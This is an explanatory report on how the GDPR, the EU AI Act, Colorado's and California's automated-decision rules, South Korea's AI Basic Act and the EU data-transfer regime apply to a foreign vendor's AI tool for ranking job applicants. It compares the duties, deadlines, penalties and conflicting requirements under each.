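# The regulatory patchwork for AI products sold across jurisdictions, and whether privacy compliance gives a competitive advantage

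## What a regulatory patchwork is and how a law reaches a foreign AI service

A regulatory patchwork is a set of laws that apply to the same product but differ from one territory to another. AI firms face one early because they can sell software in a country without opening an office there. For example, a firm might sell a tool for ranking job applicants. An employer uploads the applications for a vacancy, and the tool scores each one against the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The firm's customers are employers in Germany, Colorado, California and South Korea, but it has no staff or servers in any of those places.

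Each of these places is a jurisdiction, a territory with its own power to make and enforce law. Some lie inside others, as Germany does in the EU and Colorado and California do in the US. Two EU laws matter most to the vendor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, governs the handling of information about people. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems by level of risk. Recruitment tools are in its "high-risk" class, which carries the heaviest duties short of a ban. Colorado passed an act on automated decisions in 2026, and California and South Korea have their own privacy and AI rules. A law has extraterritorial reach when it applies to a firm outside the territory because the firm's users, or the effects of its product, are inside.

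Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes an applicant's CV and the score that the tool attaches to her name. The developer is the firm that builds an AI system (the EU word is "provider"), and the deployer is the firm that uses it on people. Here the vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer, but lawmakers define these roles differently. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page for the AI Act, a firm that builds a system for its own use in the Union, under its own name, is both a provider and a deployer. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a firm that builds a tool for internal purposes and doesn't offer it to anyone else is not a developer. A Munich employer and a Denver employer that each write their own ranking software would therefore have different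 roles.

### The GDPR: establishment, offering and monitoring

Under Article 3, the GDPR covers any processing of personal data connected with the activities of a firm's establishment in the EU, wherever the processing happens. It also applies to a firm with no establishment there if the firm's processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, paid or free, or to monitoring their behaviour in the EU.

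For an online service, an establishment in the EU may be as small as one employee who works there with some stability. The GDPR then applies to data processing connected with that person's work. This is the shared interpretation of the EU's data protection authorities, set out in the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019). A website that people in the EU can open is not enough. In one of the Board's examples, a Chinese online shop handles all its data in China but runs a marketing office in Berlin. Because the office helps make the European sales profitable, the GDPR covers the data processing behind those sales, even though the office may never handle the data. The guidelines' examples are shops, hotels and car makers, so they apply to a ranking tool only by analogy, but the analogy is close. If the vendor hired a sales representative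 in Berlin to win German employers, its ranking of applicants for those employers would very probably come directly under the GDPR.

EU law would not cover the vendor's ranking of applicants for Denver employers. The European Data Protection Board stresses that the test applies to each processing activity and not to the firm as a whole, so the law can cover some of a company's work and not the rest. The Board gives the example of a French company whose car-sharing app is available only in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. It finds that EU law covers the processing because the company does it in France. Similarly, if the ranking vendor moved its headquarters to Paris, EU law would cover its processing of Colorado applicants' data.

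The vendor currently has no one in the EU, so how the GDPR reaches it depends on its role. The GDPR separates the controller, who decides the purposes and means of processing, from the processor, who handles data on the controller's behalf. The Munich employer decides to rank applicants and why, so it is the controller, and its establishment in Germany brings it under the GDPR wherever the vendor's servers are. The vendor is a processor. On the Board's view, as summarised in Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Final Guidelines On GDPR ExtraTerritoriality*, the establishment rule does not apply directly to such a foreign processor, but it reaches the vendor indirectly because the employer must put certain data protection clauses into the contract. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, observe that service providers tend to experience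 this as pressure from their business partners rather than from a government. A small vendor may well encounter the GDPR only through its German customer's legal department.

The other two triggers could also bind the vendor directly, because they can apply to processors. Privacy World's *Article 3(2) of the GDPR and the second criterion* quotes the Board's position that a processor falls under the law when it carries out processing for a controller who is targeting people in the Union. It is doubtful that an employer that ranks applicants is "offering a service" to them, since the service goes to the employer. If the vendor ran a job board where people in Germany made their own profiles, it would much more clearly be offering them a service. Whether the tool counts as monitoring depends on what it does. Scoring a CV once is a weak case, while following candidates' public profiles for months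 to guess when they might change jobs is a strong one. If the vendor kept the applications to train its next model, it would be deciding the purpose itself. That would make it a controller for the training, and Article 3 would have to be applied again to that activity.

The GDPR applies regardless of a person's nationality. The offering and monitoring triggers depend on whether the person is in the Union at the time, as Thomas Helbing's *Territorial Scope (Article 3 GDPR)* explains, so they can cover a Brazilian on a short stay in Berlin but not a German citizen living in Denver. Under the establishment trigger, the person's location doesn't matter either, so the Munich employer must follow the GDPR when handling the data of an applicant who writes from São Paulo.

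### The EU AI Act: sale in the Union, or output used there

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to providers who place an AI system on the Union market or put it into service there, wherever they are based; to deployers in the Union; and to providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

The vendor falls within the first group as soon as it supplies the tool to a Munich employer. It needs no office, employee or server in the EU, and free supply counts as much as paid supply if it happens in the course of business. The employer is covered as a deployer. The AI Act therefore binds the vendor directly here, whereas the GDPR may reach it only through a contract. An open-source licence would not exempt the vendor, because the exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to high-risk ones.

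The output rule covers systems that are not sold or used in the Union but whose output is used there. Suppose a staffing agency in Denver runs the tool on its own account and sends a shortlist to the Munich employer, who never logs in. The European Commission's *Recital 22* page describes this kind of case, in which an EU firm contracts out a high-risk task to a firm abroad and receives the result, and gives preventing circumvention as the reason for covering it. Without the rule, an employer could avoid the Act by having a firm abroad run the system.

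The reach of this rule is uncertain. The recital, a paragraph of explanation in the law's preamble, covers output that is "intended to be used in the Union", but Article 2 doesn't mention intention. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, Part 2* (2024) treats this difference as material and describes the AI Act as much broader than the GDPR's targeting test in any case. For example, a vendor might have customers only in Colorado, one of which is a subsidiary of a Stuttgart group. If the subsidiary forwards the vendor's candidate rankings to Stuttgart, where a manager uses them to choose whom to hire, a literal reading of Article 2 makes the vendor answerable under EU law for a use it neither planned nor knew about, while a reading that follows the recital does not. The article is the binding text, but courts use recitals to interpret it, so a cautious vendor would write contracts that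 forbid customers to send results to the EU or set prices that cover the cost of the duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, left these triggers unchanged.

### Colorado: doing business there, and deciding about people there

Colorado's act concerns automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which is software that processes personal data to produce output that someone uses to make or guide a decision about an individual. Output expressly includes rankings and scores. Under the Colorado General Assembly's text, the technology is "covered" when it materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about access to or selection for employment. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. A ranked list that determines who gets an interview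 meets both conditions.

The vendor then has duties, starting on 1 January 2027, if it meets three conditions. It must be doing business in Colorado, it must develop, sell or license a covered tool, and it must have marketed, configured or licensed the tool for use in such decisions. A vendor selling a product for ranking applicants plainly meets the second and third. The act's definitions don't include "doing business in Colorado", but a firm with paying customers in Denver would struggle to argue that it does none. The supplier of a component, such as the underlying language model, counts as a developer only if it designed or marketed the component for this purpose, and not if another firm built it into a tool without the supplier's actual knowledge.

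The act protects job applicants who live in Colorado. It also protects anyone whose opportunity in Colorado is being evaluated by a firm doing business in the state, such as a Utah resident applying for a job in Denver. The German citizen in the earlier example, who lives in Denver, has no GDPR rights against a Denver employer but full rights under the Colorado act. If she applies to the Munich firm while in Germany, the position largely reverses, though her Colorado residence may still give her rights under the act if the firm also does business in Colorado. Legislators did not draft these tests to fit together, and a person can have rights under both laws or neither.

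### Privacy law and AI law

Privacy law governs what a firm may do with personal data: whether it may collect the data at all, for what purpose, for how long, and what the person concerned can demand. According to Hoofnagle and colleagues, the GDPR starts from the position that data activities are unlawful unless they have a sound basis. AI law governs what a system must do and what its makers must test, document and disclose, whether or not the data is about people. An employer that keeps applicants' details in a plain filing system without AI is subject to the GDPR but not the AI Act, while the reverse is true of an AI system that controls a water supply and contains no personal data.

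The EU AI Act and the GDPR both apply to the ranking tool, and complying with one does not satisfy the other. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force for all personal data processed in connection with the AI Act's own duties. The two laws also start to apply at different times. The AI Act mostly does not cover research and testing before a product goes to market, except for trials in real-world conditions, but if the vendor trains its model on the files of German applicants, the GDPR can apply from the first file.

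Sometimes the two are in tension. To find out whether its tool marks down applicants from a certain ethnic group, the vendor needs to know their ethnic origin, which is among the "special categories" of data that the GDPR protects most strictly. The 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council widened an exception for this purpose, but it applies only where the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

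Colorado's act is harder to classify as an AI law or a privacy law. Like an AI law, it requires developers to document their systems. Like a privacy law, it covers only technology that processes personal data and lets rejected applicants correct wrong data about themselves. The distinction is useful for understanding what a rule is for, but it is a poor guide to which statute the rule will be in.

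### One AI statute for 27 countries, many for 50 states

The EU has one AI statute for its 27 member countries, while the US has no comprehensive federal one. The EU chose a single law because diverging national rules may fragment the internal market, according to the Act's third recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU UK AI Navigator*. The same concern had led the European Commission to propose common data protection rules in 1990, as Hoofnagle and colleagues recount, while the US kept separate privacy laws for separate sectors. In *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition*, the law firm Loeb & Loeb counted 44 states with at least one AI law by March 2026, on matters from chatbot disclosure to hiring. Although the White House wants a federal standard in place of state laws, state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to a policy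 director at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, quoted in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The contrast is only partial, and it is weakest in employment, where the ranking tool is used. The EU AI Act allows Germany and the other 26 member states to keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

A vendor faces two questions. The first is how much it pays because the rules differ, beyond what any one set would cost on its own, and at what point another market stops being worth entering. The second is whether a firm that complies well with strict privacy law earns its money back. Critics of such law say it slows innovation, while its defenders say it pays off by winning customers' trust.

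## How one AI product comes under different duties

The vendor of the applicant-ranking tool now has customers in Munich, Denver, Sacramento and Seoul. Lawmakers in all four places had much the same worry, that an applicant would be denied a job because of a bad score nobody checked, but they imposed duties at different stages and on different firms. Most of the EU's duties apply before the vendor sells the tool. Colorado's matter most after a rejection, and California's fall mainly on employers that let software make hiring decisions. South Korea's law is already in force, but the government has mostly put off investigations and fines.

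### The EU: duties before the sale, and a later start

The EU AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk, though a provider can exempt one that performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and scoring applicants is profiling. The provider of an applicant-scoring system must therefore manage risks throughout the product's life, check its training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, and build in event logs and a means of human oversight. The provider then assesses the system against these requirements, attaches the CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity) and registers the system in an EU database.

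The employer's duties are lighter. It must assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. Applicants seriously affected by the decision can ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision.

The duties on recruitment tools have not started. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the duties on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They did this because the technical standards and the national authorities were both late, and keeping the old dates would have made compliance much more expensive.

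Some vendors will have even longer to comply. A high-risk system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's preamble, a single lawful sale before that date also exempts later copies of the same model on the same condition. So the vendor has a reason to make its first German sale early and then leave the design unchanged, which is difficult with AI software because suppliers often retrain and update it. The Act's original preamble treats a change as significant if the provider did not foresee it in its initial assessment, a test that is hard to apply to a tool that never had one. If the tool is meant for public authorities, such as a German city council, the vendor must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it changes nothing.

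The amendment also lets small and medium-sized firms, and "small mid-caps" that have just outgrown that category, use a simplified form for their technical documentation. It replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support their learning. But it also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to general image tools that lack reasonable safeguards against such use.

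### Colorado: an explanation within 30 days

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law requires the vendor to give each Denver customer a description of the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limits, the categories of training data as far as the vendor knows them, and instructions for human review. The vendor must also announce material updates.

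The employer must give notice before it uses the tool, and a prominent link on the application page is enough. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must send the applicant a plain description of the decision and the tool's part in it. It must also explain how to find out more, including the tool's name, version and developer and the sources of the personal data. The applicant can correct wrong facts, though not opinions, predictions or scores, and can ask for a person to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". That person must have the authority to override the decision, must look at primary evidence such as the CV, and must not simply default to the tool's output.

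Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, if he thinks it can be fixed and the firm did not commit it knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post, so early enforcement will probably be light.

### California: rules for decisions without a person

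The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) issued regulations on automated decisions under the state's 2018 privacy statute. The state approved them on 22 September 2025, according to the CPPA's status page, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. The duties for businesses that use automated decision-making technology begin on 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

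California defines ADMT more narrowly than Colorado does. Under CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), the term covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A recruiter's involvement keeps a decision outside the rules only if she knows how to interpret the output, weighs it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

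An employer covered by the rules must notify applicants before collecting the data it will feed to the tool. The notice must explain the specific purpose, the kinds of data that affect the score, how the employer uses the score, and the applicant's rights to opt out and to obtain information afterwards. The employer does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. Otherwise, it can rely on an exception for hiring, which requires that it use the tool solely to assess ability to do the job, and that the tool work for that purpose and not unlawfully discriminate. The regulations exclude a person's interest in other jobs from "performance at work", so if the vendor added a prediction of how soon each candidate would leave, its Californian customers would probably lose the hiring exception.

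The employer must also write a risk assessment before it starts using the tool, covering the tool's logic and limits, the harms to privacy and the safeguards. For a tool it was already using when the regulations took effect, it has until 31 December 2027. It must review the assessment at least every three years, and a senior executive must attest to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the firm did the work. A vendor that trained its tool on personal information must give its customers the facts they need for their assessments. If the vendor is large enough to come under the statute, it also needs its own assessment for training on Californians' data.

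### South Korea: a law in force, with fines on hold

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The act classes some AI as "high-impact", including systems that make judgments about hiring. A firm offering such AI must notify users in advance and keep plans for managing risk, explaining results, protecting users and overseeing the system. According to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, the firm can decide for itself whether its system is high-impact or ask a government agency. The act also applies to foreign firms, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A foreign firm must appoint a representative in Korea only above certain thresholds, such as 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in annual revenue from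 AI services, which a small vendor would not reach.

The Korean employer's position is much less clear. The act places duties on firms that develop AI or offer services built on it, and it distinguishes "users", who receive the service, from people affected by its results. An employer that uses the tool only for its own hiring may be just a user. The vendor would then notify the employer, and the applicant might never see the notice. Even so, the employment law firm Littler advises multinational employers to review their vendor arrangements and workplace disclosures in *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*.

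The Ministry of Science and ICT has deferred investigations and fines under South Korea's AI Basic Act for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. It also planned a task force to keep revising the act and its guidelines, according to *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, from the legal publisher Chambers. Six months after the act took effect, Korean companies were still unsure how to tell whether a system was high-impact, according to *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), in the Seoul business daily 이데일리. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine amendment bills that legislators filed between 22 June and 3 August 2026.

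### The duties side by side

| | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 | California ADMT regulations | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Vendor as provider, employer as deployer | Vendor and employer, if doing business in Colorado | For-profit employers above a size threshold that decide without human involvement; the vendor must assist | Firms that develop AI or offer services built on it; an employer hiring for itself may be only a "user" |
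| **Documents** | Vendor: risk management, technical file, self-assessment. Employer: logs for six months | Vendor: uses, limits, training data, instructions. Both: records for three years | Employer: risk assessment, with yearly filing when it does or updates one | Plans for risk, explanation, user protection and oversight |
| **What applicants are told** | That the employer uses a high-risk system | Beforehand, that the tool is in use; after a rejection, its role | Before data collection: purpose, workings, rights | Notice goes to "users", perhaps not to applicants |
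| **Explanation** | On request | Within 30 days of a rejection; more on request | On request: logic, output and its use | A general principle; privacy law adds a right for fully automated decisions |
| **Correction** | Under the GDPR | Facts, but not scores | Under the state privacy statute | Under Korean privacy law |
| **Human review** | Oversight during use; the GDPR adds review of solely automated decisions | On request, if commercially reasonable | By appeal, if the employer chooses that route over an opt-out | Oversight by the firm offering the AI |
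| **Enforcer** | National market surveillance authorities | Attorney general | CPPA and attorney general | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher; for smaller firms, whichever is lower | $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the victim is 60 or over | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
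| **Date** | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026; fines deferred for at least a year |

The penalties are hard to compare because they depend on how violations are counted and on the size of the company. Colorado's consumer protection statute counts each affected consumer separately, so a Denver employer that sent no explanations to 500 rejected applicants would face a theoretical maximum of $10 million. If California's authorities counted the same way, 500 missing notices would come to about $1.3 million. The most the EU could fine a small vendor with a turnover of €20 million for breaking the high-risk rules is €600,000. On paper, a large vendor risks more in the EU, though a small one may risk more in Colorado.

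The four laws differ in what they cover, what they require and when they take effect, and in a few places obeying one makes it harder to obey another. A firm with one compliance programme for all its markets can handle some of these problems much better than others.

### Mismatched definitions

Suppose recruiters in Denver and Sacramento each open the software's ranked list, read the top thirty applications in full, and sometimes move a candidate up or down. Colorado's act covers the Denver recruiter's decisions, because the ranking affected who got an interview. California's regulations probably do not cover the Sacramento recruiter's decisions on those thirty people, since she weighed other information and could change the result. They may cover her decisions on everyone ranked lower, because nobody read those applications and the software in effect rejected them.

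California's regulator, the CPPA, made this choice knowingly. When a commenter on the draft rules asked it to align its terms with proposed state AI legislation, the agency replied that its definition addresses a higher-risk use of the technology, "one without human involvement".

The laws also differ on which personnel decisions count. The EU's high-risk class includes promotion, dismissal and the allocation of tasks. In South Korea, one of the bills that 안 describes would add job placement, work allocation and personnel management to the high-impact class, which makes it doubtful that the class covers them now. If the vendor adapted its tool to rank employees for promotion, the tool would be high-risk in Munich but might be in no special class in Seoul.

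The vendor and its customers can handle most of these differences by using the widest definition everywhere. They treat every ranking of people at work as covered, regardless of who reads the files, and accept that they will send some notices that no law requires. But this doesn't settle who owes each duty. In Korean usage, "deployer" tends to mean a company that offers a service built on someone else's AI, whereas in Colorado and the EU it includes the employer that uses the tool on applicants. 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee complained in November 2026 that it was still unclear who has which duties. The vendor and employer can divide the work by contract, but the contract doesn't determine whom the Korean ministry will fine.

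### Different duties for the same risk

Suppose the tool misreads a CV, drops ten years of experience and ranks the applicant 340th out of 400. In Denver she would get a letter within 30 days without asking. She could then find the error, have it corrected and ask for a person to review her application. In Sacramento she would have known about the tool before she applied, and she could ask for its logic and her own result. Her employer's choice of exception would determine whether anyone had to reconsider her case. An EU employer would have to explain the tool's role if she asked, but the Act relies more on the vendor to find such faults in testing. In Seoul she might have only her rights under privacy law.

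A firm can handle much of this in a single programme, because most of the duties set minimums that it is free to exceed. If the tool stores the score, software version, input data and main factors for every applicant, the employer can produce any of the explanations from the same record. Sending every rejected applicant a letter within 30 days would meet Colorado's deadline and the others. A reviewer who meets Colorado's standard and also considers anything the applicant submits would come close to meeting California's.

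Some of the laws explicitly let firms and public bodies reuse work done to comply with another law. California's CPPA accepts a risk assessment that a firm wrote for another purpose, such as to comply with another state's law, provided the firm adds what is missing. In the EU, public bodies and some other deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights. The 2026 amendment lets them copy or refer to parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires. High-risk systems that meet the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

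The remaining local requirements are mostly formalities, but they still take work. The EU requires its own conformity assessment and registration whatever documents a company has prepared for Colorado, and California requires an executive's attestation even if the company has an EU certificate. Contracts are a more serious difficulty because many software vendors offer customers a standard promise to cover their legal losses. Colorado's act voids any clause that would protect a vendor or employer from damages for its own discriminatory acts in such decisions, although either may still buy insurance. A master contract for all markets therefore needs a Colorado exception.

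### Dates that differ and dates that move

Different compliance dates cause little trouble if they don't change. A vendor can list every duty with its earliest date and build in that order, which here means Korean notices, then Colorado and California together, then the EU. Changing dates are worse because they put firms that prepare on time at a disadvantage.

Colorado, for example, passed the first broad state law on AI, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024, and later postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 27 April 2026 a federal court blocked enforcement while a lawsuit went on, according to legal editor Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Less than three weeks later the governor signed a replacement, but its start date could also slip. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the court's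 order also barred enforcement of any replacement passed that session until the judge had ruled on a further request to block it.

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law, SB 189, dropped the core of the original. According to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026), it removed the duty to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the requirement that deployers have a risk management programme, and the annual impact assessment. It also removed the duties to notify the attorney general. The requirements for advance notice, explanation of an adverse decision, correction, human review and vendor documentation survived in some form.

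A firm that had prepared for June 2026 therefore lost the main legal benefit of its most expensive work. Under the 2024 law, compliance created a presumption that the firm had taken reasonable care, so its risk programme also helped defend it against claims. Under the new act, compliance is no defence to a claim under any other law. State discrimination law still applies, with fault divided between vendor and employer, so the old test results remain useful as evidence but no longer give the firm that presumption.

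The firm can still use its inventory of systems, vendor documents, notices and appeals procedure after editing them. Davis Wright Tremaine advises firms to build on the privacy programmes they already run. The abandoned impact assessments can contribute to California's risk assessments, which is some help to a firm with customers in both states but not to one that sells only in Colorado.

The inventory does need another look. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the new law's scope significantly narrower, and the law requires much less of firms. But its definition of the technology is broader, as Marmor and colleagues point out, and covers software that makes no inference, such as a program that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range. An online form that rejects everyone who ticks "no driving licence" could therefore be covered, and a firm that had listed only its "AI systems"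 would have missed it.

No compliance programme can fully adjust to changing deadlines. A cautious firm can reduce the disruption by first building what several laws require, such as the applicant record and the explanation letter, and leaving what only one law requires until late. Even this is difficult in Colorado, because the duty to send explanations starts on 1 January 2027, which is also the attorney general's deadline for adopting rules on what they must contain.

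### When obeying one rule strains another

In all the mismatches so far, a firm can at least do more than a given law requires, but that does not work when one law requires information that another prohibits the firm from collecting.

Age checks are the clearest example. The ranking tool doesn't need them, but an AI image generator that can make pornography does. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires such a service to check users' ages by "highly effective" means, such as matching a face to an identity document. The UK GDPR requires the same service to collect no more personal data than it needs, so one regulator can penalise it for weak checks and another for collecting too much data. In California, under the CPPA's regulations, a firm that uses ADMT can't make people open an account or supply extra information to opt out. If the firm can carry out the request without knowing who is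 asking, it must. So a firm that already holds a user's passport scan for an age check can't require that scan before letting the user opt out.

Firms usually handle this tension by using an outside checker that reports only "over 18" and then deletes the document. This reduces the tension but does not remove it, because someone still has to examine the person's document or face. The firm must also be able to show that its checks work while holding very little evidence about each one.

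The conflict over bias testing directly affects the ranking vendor, which can't check its tool for ethnic bias without the ethnic data that the GDPR restricts. Asking applicants for consent is a weak solution, because they may feel that they can't refuse. The vendor can test for sex and age bias under the ordinary rules, because the GDPR doesn't treat sex and age as special categories of data.

The original AI Act offered the exception for bias testing only to providers of high-risk systems, and placed it among the high-risk provisions, which now apply from December 2027. The European Parliament and Council moved it to a new Article 4a, which providers can already use, so that they can test before they are required to. They also extended it to employers and other deployers, and to providers of systems that are not high-risk. These groups may test for bias under the exception but do not have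 to.

The firm must show that no other data would do, pseudonymise the sensitive data, control who sees it, record why it was necessary, and delete it once the firm has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The data must also not reach "other parties", which is awkward for a hosted tool because the Munich employer can ask applicants about their origins but the vendor runs the model. It is unclear whether a vendor that handles data on the employer's behalf is an "other party". If it is, the employer would have to run the test itself, with a tool it did not build.

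Colorado, by contrast, gives the vendor strong reasons to keep proof of its testing. The vendor may be liable there for its share of a discriminatory decision, and it must keep records that show compliance for at least three years. A single worldwide test file would not meet either place's requirements well. The vendor can keep the test results, software versions and corrections for as long as Colorado requires, and delete the German applicants' ethnic data when Article 4a requires it. It therefore needs separate test data for each territory, even if it uses the same method and reports in all of them.

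## Rules on where data may be kept and sent

Governments restrict where personal data may go. Some have transfer rules, which let data leave a territory if the sender meets certain conditions. Others require data localisation, which means keeping or processing the data within a territory. Customers can also demand localisation by contract. The GDPR does not generally require data to stay in the EU, but a Munich employer may still insist on a German server to avoid dealing with the transfer rules.

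Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool is a company in Texas, and an applicant in Augsburg sends her CV to the Munich employer.

### The routes out of the EU

The GDPR restricts transfers to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) but doesn't define a transfer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set out a test in *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). A transfer happens when a controller or processor whose work falls under the GDPR discloses personal data, or makes it available, to another controller or processor in such a country. This can happen without a copy leaving the EU, as when a vendor's support engineer in Texas opens a file on a Frankfurt server.

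The easiest route for sending personal data out of the EU is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects the data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission's *Data protection adequacy for non-EU countries* explains that the sender then needs no further safeguard. Japan, Switzerland and the UK have such decisions, and the Commission added Brazil on 26 January 2026. South Korea has had one since 2021, and the decision passed its first review in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission concluded first review of South Korea adequacy decision* (2026). The decision on the US covers only firms that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a set of privacy commitments that US authorities enforce.

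Without an adequacy decision, most senders would use standard contractual clauses, a text the Commission has approved and that sender and recipient both sign. Corporate groups can use binding corporate rules instead, and the GDPR allows transfers without either in specific situations. Because a contract can't bind the destination's government, the sender must check whether the law and practice there allow the recipient to keep its promises. If they don't, the sender must add protections that make up for the shortfall or stop sending the data.

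TikTok failed this check, and the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) fined it €530 million, including €485 million for unlawful transfers. Staff in China had remotely opened European users' data stored in Singapore and the US. TikTok relied on standard clauses and extra safeguards, but its own assessment listed Chinese laws, including those on counter-espionage and national intelligence, that differ materially from EU standards. TikTok argued that these laws did not apply to remote access, but the regulator held that it had not shown that the data was protected. TikTok also admitted that some of the data had been stored in China, after telling the inquiry that none had. Ireland's High Court upheld the finding and the fine in June 2026 but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending the transfers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer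 ban*). The same transfer rules apply to an AI vendor whose staff can open customers' files from abroad.

The standard clauses also have a gap, because the Commission wrote the 2021 version for recipients whose processing is not itself subject to the GDPR. If the Texas vendor opened a Berlin sales office and so became directly subject to it, the clauses would no longer fit. The EDPB noted in 2023 that the Commission was preparing another set for such recipients.

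### One CV, from upload to training

The applicant uploads her CV to the employer's careers page, which is not a transfer because the employer is in Germany. Creating a profile on a job board that the vendor ran from Texas would not be a transfer either, because a person who hands over her own data is neither a controller nor a processor. But if the board then passed her profile to a hosting company in Texas, that would be a transfer, assuming the GDPR covered the board, as it probably would. The EDPB gives the example of a non-EU clothing website that collects an Italian customer's address and gives it to a non-EU contractor.

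The careers page may be a form hosted on the vendor's server. The EDPB's examples don't quite settle whether uploading a CV to that form counts as a transfer by the employer, but the vendor would be collecting the CV on the employer's behalf, so a prudent employer would treat it as one.

When the employer's system sends the CV to Texas for scoring, a controller in the EU is transferring data to a processor abroad and needs a legal mechanism to do so. If the vendor has joined the Data Privacy Framework, that is enough; otherwise the two firms need the standard contractual clauses and an assessment of US law. If the vendor's tool then passes the CV to a language model run by another company, the GDPR's transfer rules cover that onward transfer as well, so the vendor must make sure the protection continues.

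The tool then writes a log with the score, the software version and perhaps the whole text of the CV. Firms can easily overlook logs when mapping their data, because engineers often treat them as technical records. But a log that contains personal data is subject to the same rules as the CV. If the vendor uses an outside monitoring service in a third country, storing the log there is another transfer, and so is giving that service access to a log kept in Frankfurt.

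Next, suppose the vendor has people at a contractor in Manila check a sample of the scores. The Philippines has no adequacy decision, and the US decision does not cover data sent on to other countries, so the vendor's contract must require the contractor to give the data the same protection. Under the standard clauses, someone must also consider what Philippine authorities could demand. Using a contractor in São Paulo or Seoul would be much simpler, because the Commission has found that both countries protect data adequately.

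The result can also depend on who employs the reviewer, because under the EDPB's test a transfer needs two separate parties. An employee of a Polish company who opens its database from his laptop abroad is part of the company, so no transfer occurs. Likewise, a Manila reviewer on the vendor's own payroll would not create a further transfer, while one employed by the vendor's Philippine subsidiary probably would. The risk to the applicant is much the same in both cases. The EDPB recognises this and says that a firm must still weigh foreign laws under its general security duties, and may have to conclude that it can't lawfully do the work in that country.

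The vendor may also want to keep the CV to train its next model. The employer would then be passing data to another controller for that firm's own purpose, which requires a different module of the standard clauses. More importantly, even with a valid transfer route, the employer would need a legal basis for sharing the CV, and the vendor would need one for using it. If someone could extract the CV from the finished model, each copy of the model sent abroad could be another transfer.

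### The legal standing of the EU-US framework

Sending data from the EU to Texas depends on a decision the European Commission adopted in July 2023. The EU's Court of Justice annulled its two predecessors, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because of US surveillance law and the lack of judicial remedies for Europeans. The EU's General Court upheld the current decision on 3 September 2025 in a case brought by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). His appeal to the Court of Justice is pending.

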